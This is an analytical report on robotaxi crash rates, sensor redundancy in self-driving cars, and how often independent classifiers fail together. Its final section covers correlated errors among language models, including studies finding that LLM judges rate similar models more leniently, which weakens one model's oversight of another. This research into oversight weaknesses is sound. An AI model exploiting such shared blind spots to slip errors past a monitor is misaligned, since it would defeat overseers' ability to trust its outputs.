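The 95% range for μ runs from 4.1, at which nine or more crashes would occur 2.5% of the time, to 17.1, at which nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing 500,000 miles by these numbers gives a range from one crash per 122,000 miles to one per 29,000.

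The mileage is uncertain too. Fortune (2026) puts the fleet's paid miles through November at about 700,000, which would mean one crash per 78,000 miles.

Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, using a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. That rate seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles raises it to about one per 300,000 miles, which reduces the ratio to between five and six. Electrek also estimated a human rate that includes unreported crashes, one per 200,000 miles, and on that basis Tesla crashed a little under four times as often.

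Even this is probably too harsh on Tesla, because its reports include contacts that few people would report and crashes that its software didn't cause. In May 2026 Tesla published the descriptions of its first 17 crashes, which it had redacted until then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that a few were concerning but most were not the system's fault. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648*, for instance, reproduces Tesla's account of an incident with a city bus while the robotaxi was stopped at a red light.

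### The same method with newer data

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. Its federal reports through September contain 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with monitors and 24 without, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) gives the driverless distance by the end of September as nearly 3.2 million kilometres (two million miles).

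| Period | Supervision | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | Monitor in every car | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 | 29,000 to 122,000 |
| July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Monitors | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| January to September 2026 | Nobody in the car | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

Tesla's driverless cars had a slightly lower crash rate than its supervised ones, but the ranges overlap so much that the true rate may not have changed. Removing the monitors did not clearly raise the rate, perhaps because Tesla began with its easiest routes or because the monitors had prevented few crashes.

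Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead argues from this that the service is becoming less safe. But mileage rose even faster, so the crash rate seems to have fallen. Tesla had driven 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July and perhaps 500,000 by the end of that month, which would mean one crash per 56,000 miles up to then and one per 100,000 afterwards. The apparent improvement could also be due to chance or a change in what Tesla counts. A reader commented on Electrek that the company may have started including the Cybercab's test miles.

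In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was steering the car instead of the driving software, usually after the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes and would omit any successful takeovers.

Waymo's crash rate may not be very different from Tesla's when minor contacts are included. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have together filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. If all of these reports had come from Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo's rate would be about one per 100,000 miles. The real rate must be lower, since some reports came from Zoox or from supervised cars, and companies had to report more trivial incidents before the 2025 rule change. A count of all contacts is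 a poor basis for judging either fleet because it mixes scraped bumpers with dangerous crashes.

A better comparison would filter Tesla's crashes as IIHS did for other companies. If 22% of the 24 driverless crashes were serious enough for a person to report, that would be about five crashes, or 2.5 per million miles. This rate is between the IIHS figures for Waymo and human drivers, but with only five crashes, the true rate could easily match either. If half of Tesla's crashes qualified, the rate would be six per million miles, which is higher than the rate for human drivers. Someone would have to read and classify the 24 crash descriptions to determine how many qualify.

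### How severe Tesla's crashes are

EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour for Tesla's first 17 robotaxi crashes and found no major injuries. Waymo reports that in 41% of its collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than one mile an hour. Both sets of crashes are mostly minor, but the figures aren't comparable because EVwire's measures how fast the car was travelling and Waymo's measures how much the crash changed its speed. A car travelling at 6 miles an hour can lose almost no speed when it brushes a pole, while a stopped car's speed can change sharply when a truck hits it.

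Injuries allow a more direct comparison. Motorhead mentions two injury crashes with monitors present and one without. The crash without a monitor led to hospital treatment, and seems to be the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A Model Y drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone in Dallas in September 2026, and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care. Lidar might have measured the hole, but its pulses would arrive from a distance at such a shallow angle that few would reach the bottom.

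Tesla's driverless cars had one injury crash in two million miles, or 0.5 per million, slightly below Waymo's 0.67. The 95% range runs from almost zero to 2.8, so Tesla's rate could be lower than Waymo's or four times as high. There may also have been a second injury crash, because Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin, at 5 miles an hour, that led to hospital treatment, but doesn't make clear whether a human was supervising.

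Injury counts for recent crashes can rise as companies update their reports. According to AutoGuide's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Had 14 Crashes In Less Than a Year*, Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as property damage, then updated the report in December to include injuries and a hospitalization.

Loynds also lists a human-supervised Cybercab's crash in Florida at 53 miles an hour, with the injuries "unknown". An average speed of 6 miles an hour doesn't rule out a severe crash as the service expands.

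Crash frequency figures also don't show whether a crash was less severe than it would have been with a human driver. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica who had run out from behind an SUV that blocked the view. According to Waymo's account, reported by Electrek, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which removes almost 90% of its kinetic energy. Using a model of a human driver, Waymo estimated that a human would have hit the child at about twice the car's impact speed.

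### Dolgov's ceiling and Tesla's reply

In a talk quoted by DSHR's Blog, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov called cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. But he said that for a car that has to be far safer than human drivers, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

As a simplified example, suppose a camera-only car has ten crashes per million miles. Better software could prevent nine of them, but the tenth happens because the image contains too little information. If each round of training halves the preventable crashes, the rate falls from 10 to 5.5, then 3.3, then 2.1, and approaches 1. Lidar and radar would lower that minimum by supplying the missing information.

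Dolgov's examples include a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. These examples, which Waymo chose, show that the floor exists but not how high it is. Its height depends on how often such scenes occur and on whether a camera-only car slows down when it can't see well.

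He adds that the sensors are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, the first stage of the network, and the software then combines their outputs into one view of the scene. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about fusion, and provides little evidence about the separate channels that Mobileye uses.

Tesla replies that its software keeps improving as its cars supply more data, and it has 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions to draw on, according to 苏. Before the Austin launch, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere" (The Standard). In July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, said that the driverless fleet had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026), and presented this as vindication of using only cameras.

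A distance of 380,000 miles is far too short to show that Tesla's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. At the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, drivers would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time. They would average 0.08 serious-injury crashes, so they would nearly always have none. Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the benchmark.

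Tesla's figures don't confirm Dolgov's ceiling either, although DSHR's Blog quotes Electrek's view that they line up with it. A new system can have a high crash rate because its software is immature, even if it is far from the limit of its sensors. Evidence for a ceiling would be a crash rate that stopped falling while the software and training data kept improving, and 24 crashes are too few to show that.

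### What else differs between the fleets

Suppose Tesla did turn out to crash more per mile in comparable conditions. Lidar would be only one of many possible reasons.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Driverless miles | 271 million by June 2026 | 2 million by September 2026 |
| Cities | 15 US cities; the safety data cover only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta | Driverless in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa by July 2026 |
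| Maps | Uses roads mapped in advance | Aims for software that works anywhere |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Can also drive it |
| People supervising | None in the miles counted | Monitors at first, and a safety driver in the Bay Area |
| Disclosure | Miles by city and a downloadable list of crashes | Total miles, and crash descriptions since May 2026 |

DSHR's Blog gives Waymo's total of 15 cities, and *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) lists Tesla's driverless cities. The point about Waymo's maps comes from Quartz (2026).

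Location alone can produce large differences in crash rates. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved from San Francisco to Phoenix could appear three times safer without any change to its cars.

Operating hours matter especially when comparing sensors. Tesla's service in Austin used to stop at 11 p.m., as Loynds notes, which kept its cars off the road for much of the night. If a company keeps camera-only cars out of darkness and bad weather, the weakness of cameras in those conditions will limit its service instead of raising its crash rate. Tesla now runs around the clock, so its newer figures should be more informative about driving at night.

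Austin is the only one of the five areas in Waymo's safety data that is also on Tesla's driverless list. Waymo has covered 21 million miles there, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles and no serious ones. Tesla doesn't publish its mileage by city, so no matching figure is available. Even with that figure, a comparison would cover the two companies' entire systems, including their software, training data, speeds and remote staff. The Dongchedi road test found large differences between cars that all relied on cameras, so Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates could differ even if lidar had no effect.

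### A test that could isolate lidar

Waymo could answer much of the question by replaying its recorded drives through two versions of its software, one with all the sensors and one with lidar switched off. The roads, weather, traffic and maps would then be identical.

The camera-and-radar version would need its own training, because cutting off the lidar data from a model trained with it would repeat BEVFusion's collapse. Both versions should get the same training data and engineering effort, or the results would reflect differences in those instead of in the sensors. A third version with only cameras would show what radar adds.

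The engineers would record which pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles in the car's path each version missed, for how many cycles it missed them, and how far away it first detected the rest. They would need human labellers to establish what was really there, because using the lidar data as ground truth would unfairly favour the version with lidar. They could also run lidar alone to measure the error correlation ρ directly.

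A recorded drive can be replayed only until the version without lidar acts differently from the real car. If it brakes half a second later, for example, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and the engineers would have to continue the scene in a simulator. The simulator could also estimate the impact speed of any collision, so the engineers could measure severity separately from frequency. The results would then depend partly on how realistic the simulated images were, particularly in glare and fog.

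A road trial would avoid that, and would come closer to the controlled experiments that Liu asks for in DSHR's Blog. Waymo could randomly assign cars to drive with or without lidar. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of its injury-crash rate, it would need about 35 million miles in each group. Its fleet drove around 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so the trial would take four or five months. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling of its serious-injury crash rate, it would need about two billion miles in each group.

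Such a trial would be hard to justify without safety drivers, because a doubled rate would mean about 23 more injury crashes in the group without lidar. As a cheaper compromise, engineers could run the version without lidar in the background of normal trips, with no control over the car, and log every moment when it would have acted differently.

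## Whether classifiers given different inputs fail independently

Mobileye's separate-channel design depends on the claim that a camera-only channel and a channel using only radar and lidar rarely fail at the same moment. Researchers can test this claim without crash data.

### Two channels that can each drive

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one driving with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar alone. Each system has to detect every kind of object and build its own model of the surroundings. The finished car carries both, with the cameras as the main system and the radar and lidar as a backup. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iOS phone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

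On its safety page, Mobileye puts the probability of missing a critical object at the product of the two channels' probabilities. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, works through an example. A human driver has an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, and Weast, a vice president at Mobileye, wants a sensing system that fails no more than once in 10 million hours. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Each channel alone would be five times worse than a human driver, but the pair would be 2,000 times better. (Weast writes 10,000 times, which doesn't match his own figures.)

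Multiplying the failure rates of independent channels also reduces the testing needed. A fused system has to be tested against the whole target, and every software update restarts the count of test hours. A channel that needs only 10,000 hours between failures can be tested with 100 cars in a few months. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that separate channels need tens of thousands of hours of data, while a fused system needs hundreds of millions.

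The table applies the joint-failure formula to Weast's two channels, treating each hour of driving as one chance to fail.

| Error correlation ρ | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 50 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.25 | 40,000 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the pair is slightly worse than a human driver.

### How independent the channels have to be

Mobileye's researchers didn't assume perfect independence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as chance would produce:

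P(both) ≤ *c* × P(first) × P(second)

When three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, the vote misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability *p*, any given pair misses together with probability at most *cp*². There are three pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to false alarms, so the total error probability is at most 6*cp*². For a target of one error in a billion and a *c* of 1, each subsystem can err about once in 77,000 cases. Testing then takes on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

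A small *c* is a much stronger assumption than a small ρ. For equally reliable subsystems, *c* = 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*. If ρ is 0.01 and each subsystem errs once in 77,000 cases, *c* is about 770, and the bound on the error rate is 770 times the target. Keeping *c* fixed while the subsystems improve would require ρ to shrink roughly in proportion to *p*.

The 2017 paper defends the assumption with physics. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, and irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that a camera will then miss objects while a lidar will report objects that aren't there, so the two still won't make the same kind of mistake. This is only partly right, because fog also shortens a lidar's range and makes it miss objects. The paper argues more convincingly that a lidar that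 reports danger everywhere in fog will make the car drive slowly, which reduces the severity of any error that follows.

The argument from physics also applies only to errors that begin in the sensors, not to the software and calibration faults that Possenti and colleagues describe. Separate channels avoid some of these faults, but both could still depend on the same clock or map. Both channels also receive input from the same street, so their errors can share an external cause, unlike the crashes of two phones, which each have their own internal causes.

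Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) say in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a long time between failures is critical but not sufficient for safety, and that a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

### Why Mobileye doesn't train one network on everything

Mobileye's second argument for separate channels is that a fused network is slow to learn to use camera data. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call this the shortcut learning problem in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. In their model, radar and lidar data are easy to learn from and camera data are hard. If radar and lidar are each wrong in one case in 1,000, a fused network soon gets nearly every training example right using only those two. It learns to use the camera only from the rare examples on which they disagree, which takes roughly 1,000 times as long as training a camera network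 separately.

This theorem concerns an invented problem whose errors are independent by construction. Still, BEVFusion depends almost entirely on lidar, as one would expect from the theorem. Separate training is one remedy. Another is to hide the lidar data during part of the training, which is how CMT's developers got a fused detector to use its cameras.

Separate channels need a way to combine answers that aren't yes or no. Three systems can vote on whether to brake, but three slightly different estimates of the lane's position have no majority. Mobileye solves this by having a primary system propose an answer and a "guardian" system check it. If the guardian rejects the answer, a fallback system supplies another. At least two of the three must fail before the car uses a wrong answer. The error rate is again proportional to *p*² only if the failures are independent.

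### Image classifiers trained apart

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues tested the independence assumption on problems far simpler than driving, and they present their findings as preliminary. They trained pairs of small neural networks to classify the same pictures, either handwritten letters or tiny colour photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method for setting starting weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

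| Training data | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Using different training data lowered it, but not nearly enough to make the errors independent. On the letters, two networks trained on different data are each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of the time, but at a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong about 6% of the time.

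The errors may be correlated because some pictures are harder than others. If so, the errors might be independent among pictures of equal difficulty, as camera and lidar errors are within each kind of weather in the fog example. The researchers sorted the pictures into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. In the most uncertain group, networks with different training data had correlations of about 0.23 to 0.28, lower but still clearly above zero.

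In the most confident groups the correlation was close to 1, so when both networks were highly confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. Some of those pictures may have been mislabeled, which would make two correct networks appear to err together. If the labels were correct, this is the worst kind of joint error for a car, because neither disagreement nor low confidence would reveal it.

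### Training the correlation away

The researchers then tried to make the networks' errors differ by adding a penalty. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty discouraged the other from giving that same answer a high probability. A weight set how much the penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

A light penalty lowered the correlation on letters to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. The heaviest penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but it also reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%, so the networks erred on different letters largely because they made more errors overall.

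With five networks, the heaviest penalty lowered the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but one network's accuracy fell to 39%. The share of letters that at least three of the five got right fell from 92% to 64%, so a system that decides by majority would be much less accurate.

Even without any penalty, the five networks showed how little redundancy can help when every network gets the same input. Each was right on about 91% of letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4% of letters.

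### The same digit from five angles

The experiment closest to sensor diversity used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. The researchers rotated each digit to five angles, made a flat picture of each view, and gave each of five networks the pictures from one angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25, far lower than among the networks that all saw the same letter.

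No single network was right more than 82% of the time, but at least one of the five was right 97% of the time. Adding up their probabilities and choosing the most likely digit gave 89% accuracy, so using different inputs helped a lot. If the networks had failed independently, their individual error rates imply that all five would have been wrong on about one digit in 1,100, but they were all wrong on about one in 33. Training them to be less correlated brought no further benefit.

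The comparison with the letters is weaker than it looks. The angled-view networks were right only 70% to 82% of the time and had 10,000 training examples, compared with tens of thousands for the letter networks. A network given a nearly edge-on view of an "8" makes many errors unrelated to the digit's difficulty, and these are unlikely to coincide with another network's errors. Poor views may therefore account for part of the lower correlation. A fair control would give five networks the same angle of the same digits, but the paper reports no such test.

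Using different angles is more like placing several cameras in different positions than like combining different types of sensor, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Errors from a lidar and a camera might be less correlated than errors from two views of one digit because the sensors rely on different physics, or more correlated because fog and distance affect both.

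### What it costs to prove that errors are independent

The cost of testing motivated the researchers, who estimated it from German traffic in 2019. In their most favourable case, human drivers cause one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres and one labelled camera frame every 10 metres is enough, which gives 25 billion frames per fatal accident. If the car must be ten times safer than a human, and perception may account for half the remaining risk, perception can make at most one fatal error in 500 billion frames. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as many frames without an error, or 1.5 trillion. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

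Redundancy changes the total dramatically if the errors are independent:

| System | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three channels, ρ = 0.01 | 5 billion |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the two-channel test about 700 times longer, and the classifiers' correlations were at least ten times higher than that.

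Gottschalk and colleagues' proof that showing a low ρ uses up this saving starts from the best case, in which the true correlation is zero. An estimate from *N* pairs of observations will still scatter around zero by about 1/√*N*. To conclude that ρ is no larger than *p*, which is roughly what full redundancy requires, the scatter multiplied by a confidence factor *z* must be no larger than *p*:

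*z* / √*N* ≤ *p*, so *N* ≥ *z*² / *p*²

If two channels each err at rate *p* and fail independently, they fail together at rate *p*², which is the rate the whole system has to meet. Testing the system directly takes about 3/*p*² observations. Proving that the channels' errors have low correlation takes about *z*²/*p*², where *z*² is about 2.7 at the lowest confidence level considered. If each channel errs once in 1,000 cases, the direct test takes about 3 million cases and proving low correlation takes about 2.7 million.

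The formula is an approximation that isn't well suited to rare yes-or-no events, but a simpler argument gives the same result. Correlation matters because it produces joint failures. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a million cases, someone has to check a few million cases for them. Knowing each channel's error rate precisely doesn't help, because two channels with the same error rate could always fail together or never do so. The only alternative to checking that many cases is to argue for independence on other grounds, such as physics, and Mobileye's case relies on such an argument.

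### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers had the same argument decades earlier about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

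Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, which differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

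Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Many pairs of programs never failed together, but some did so far more often than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. From the published counts, the correlation between their failures is about 0.59, in the same range as the image classifiers'.

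About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If testing has the same effect on perception software, the channels' failures could become more correlated as the channels improve.

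Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have prevented the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the critics' own experiments never tested for independence. A NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities tested for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson add that programs with unrelated faults can still fail together, because certain inputs lead each program into a difficult part of its own calculation.

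Voting still removed roughly 94% of failures. A single program failed on average seven times in 10,000, and a group of three failed about four times in 100,000. If the failures had been independent, the group's rate would have been about one in a million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method is growing again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

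The 27 programs all received the same input. Separate sensor channels receive different inputs, so they ought to fail together less often. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues applied voting to perception in a driving simulator, but they also gave every detector the same camera images. Their three-way vote could tolerate one corrupted network. However, they had corrupted each network separately, so the result doesn't show how often natural errors coincide.

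### Estimating reliability from disagreements

Labelling is a large part of the cost of testing, so a method that works without labels would be valuable. This is possible in principle with three sensors whose errors are independent, because their error rates can be calculated from how often each pair disagrees. Suppose the first sensor disagrees with the second in 2.96% of cases and with the third in 3.94%, while the second and third disagree in 4.88%. The only small error rates that fit all three figures are 1% for the first sensor, 2% for the second and 3% for the third. A fleet could collect such figures from ordinary driving without anyone checking what was really on the road.

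Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried a method of this general kind on Waymo's public dataset. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a map that records only whether something is present at each place, then fitted a statistical model to the maps. Their estimates of the sensors' reliability were close but weren't robust to changes in the model's parameters. Without the true answers, an engineer would have no obvious way to tell which parameter values give accurate estimates.

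Joint errors cause a more serious problem. If a camera and a lidar both miss the same objects in fog, 1% of the time, and a radar is always right, then the camera and lidar never disagree, but each disagrees with the radar in 1% of cases. The simple method above would give the camera and lidar error rates of zero and the radar an error rate of 1%. Any method that relies on disagreement needs some assumption about how often sensors are wrong together, which is the quantity in question.

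### Real cameras and lidars

With labelled data, researchers can count joint misses directly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it. They don't report ρ, but their counts are enough to calculate it.

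| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The overall correlation of 0.40 is lower than for classifiers given identical pictures and higher than for the angled digits. The errors are correlated partly because distant objects are harder to detect with both sensors, but they remain correlated within each distance band. The lidar detector finds 72% of the objects the camera detector misses under 10 metres, but only 24% of those it misses beyond 50 metres.

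Some joint misses are also predictable. Of the distant pedestrians with few laser points on them, 82% were missed by both detectors. Such errors will recur under the same conditions, even with both sensors. The camera helps most with small objects. It was the only detector to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

These figures probably overstate how often a car would miss something important. They count misses at single moments, including misses of objects that are partly hidden or too far away to matter, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps enough with the real one. The results also depend on the two detectors chosen and on the confidence threshold. They cover only missed detections, so they can't show whether Mobileye is right that cameras and lidars make different kinds of error in fog.

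The largest uncertainty is whether a correlation measured when detectors miss a third or half of all objects also applies to errors that occur once in 10,000 hours. The correlation for these rare errors could be much lower, because a production system would already handle most distant and half-hidden objects, or higher, if the errors that remain after years of development involve objects that are hard for every sensor to detect. If the lowest value in the table, 0.16, applied to Weast's two channels, they would fail together about once in 62,000 hours, slightly less often than a human driver has an injury accident.

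No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the error correlation between a real radar and either a camera or a lidar. The gap is serious because radar's weaknesses overlap least with the camera's, and Mobileye's backup channel depends on radar. The nuScenes car carried five radars, so researchers could make a first estimate of the correlation by running a radar-only detector on the same scenes.

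## Shared errors in language models and medical classifiers

Classifiers that aren't used for driving can also have the equivalent of a second sensor, which is another source of information about whatever they classify. For example, giving a medical classifier both an X-ray and an ultrasound image of the same lump is similar to adding radar to a camera. A second program that reads the same information doesn't add a source, so asking several language models the same question is like running several detectors on one camera's images.

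### When two language models are both wrong

Developers often have one language model check another's work, or ask several models and take the majority answer. This catches few errors if all the models make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using recorded answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

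| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that a model with the wrong answer picks at random among a Helm question's three wrong options. Many questions include one wrong option that matches a common mistake, so when two unrelated models are both wrong, they would probably choose the same option more often than the one-third chance rate.

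This measure differs from the error correlation ρ, which registers only whether both models are wrong, not whether they give the same wrong answer. The distinction doesn't arise for missed detections, because there is only one way to miss a pedestrian, but it matters a lot for multiple-choice questions. If two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement shows that at least one has erred, but if they give the same wrong answer, the agreement looks like confirmation.

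When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the rate rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The most accurate models, which a developer would most like to pair, are therefore the most likely to share their remaining errors. Models from different companies can also share errors. One Helm model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

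Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors of more accurate models. Mistakes in the key weren't the main cause of shared errors on at least one other task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible label errors, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Different models' errors still had a correlation of about 0.65 by the measures least sensitive to extreme values.

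The same experiment separates random errors from repeatable ones. One model's repeated answers to the same question scattered independently around the model's average. Averaging many answers removes this scatter but not the error that recurs each time.

### A similarity score, worked through

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap, in which questions two models get wrong and in which wrong answers they give. Their score, called CAPA, measures how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce:

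CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on four, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those four. They would therefore agree on about 65.3% of the questions by chance.

Now suppose the two models are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and pick the same wrong option on nine of the 12. They agree on 81 questions, so CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.45. If they had picked different options on all 12, CAPA would be 0.19. The correlation ρ is 0.5 in both cases. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it can distinguish a confident shared error from a near tie.

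Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. The models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the rise in similarity.

The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% to the Qwen model's 41% when the questions had an answer key. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, every judge still gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will accept the wrong answers they produce.

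### How little extra models add

A correlation between pairs can be converted into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

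Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators often disagreed. Questions of law usually have firmer answers, but voting didn't help there either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't show which one.

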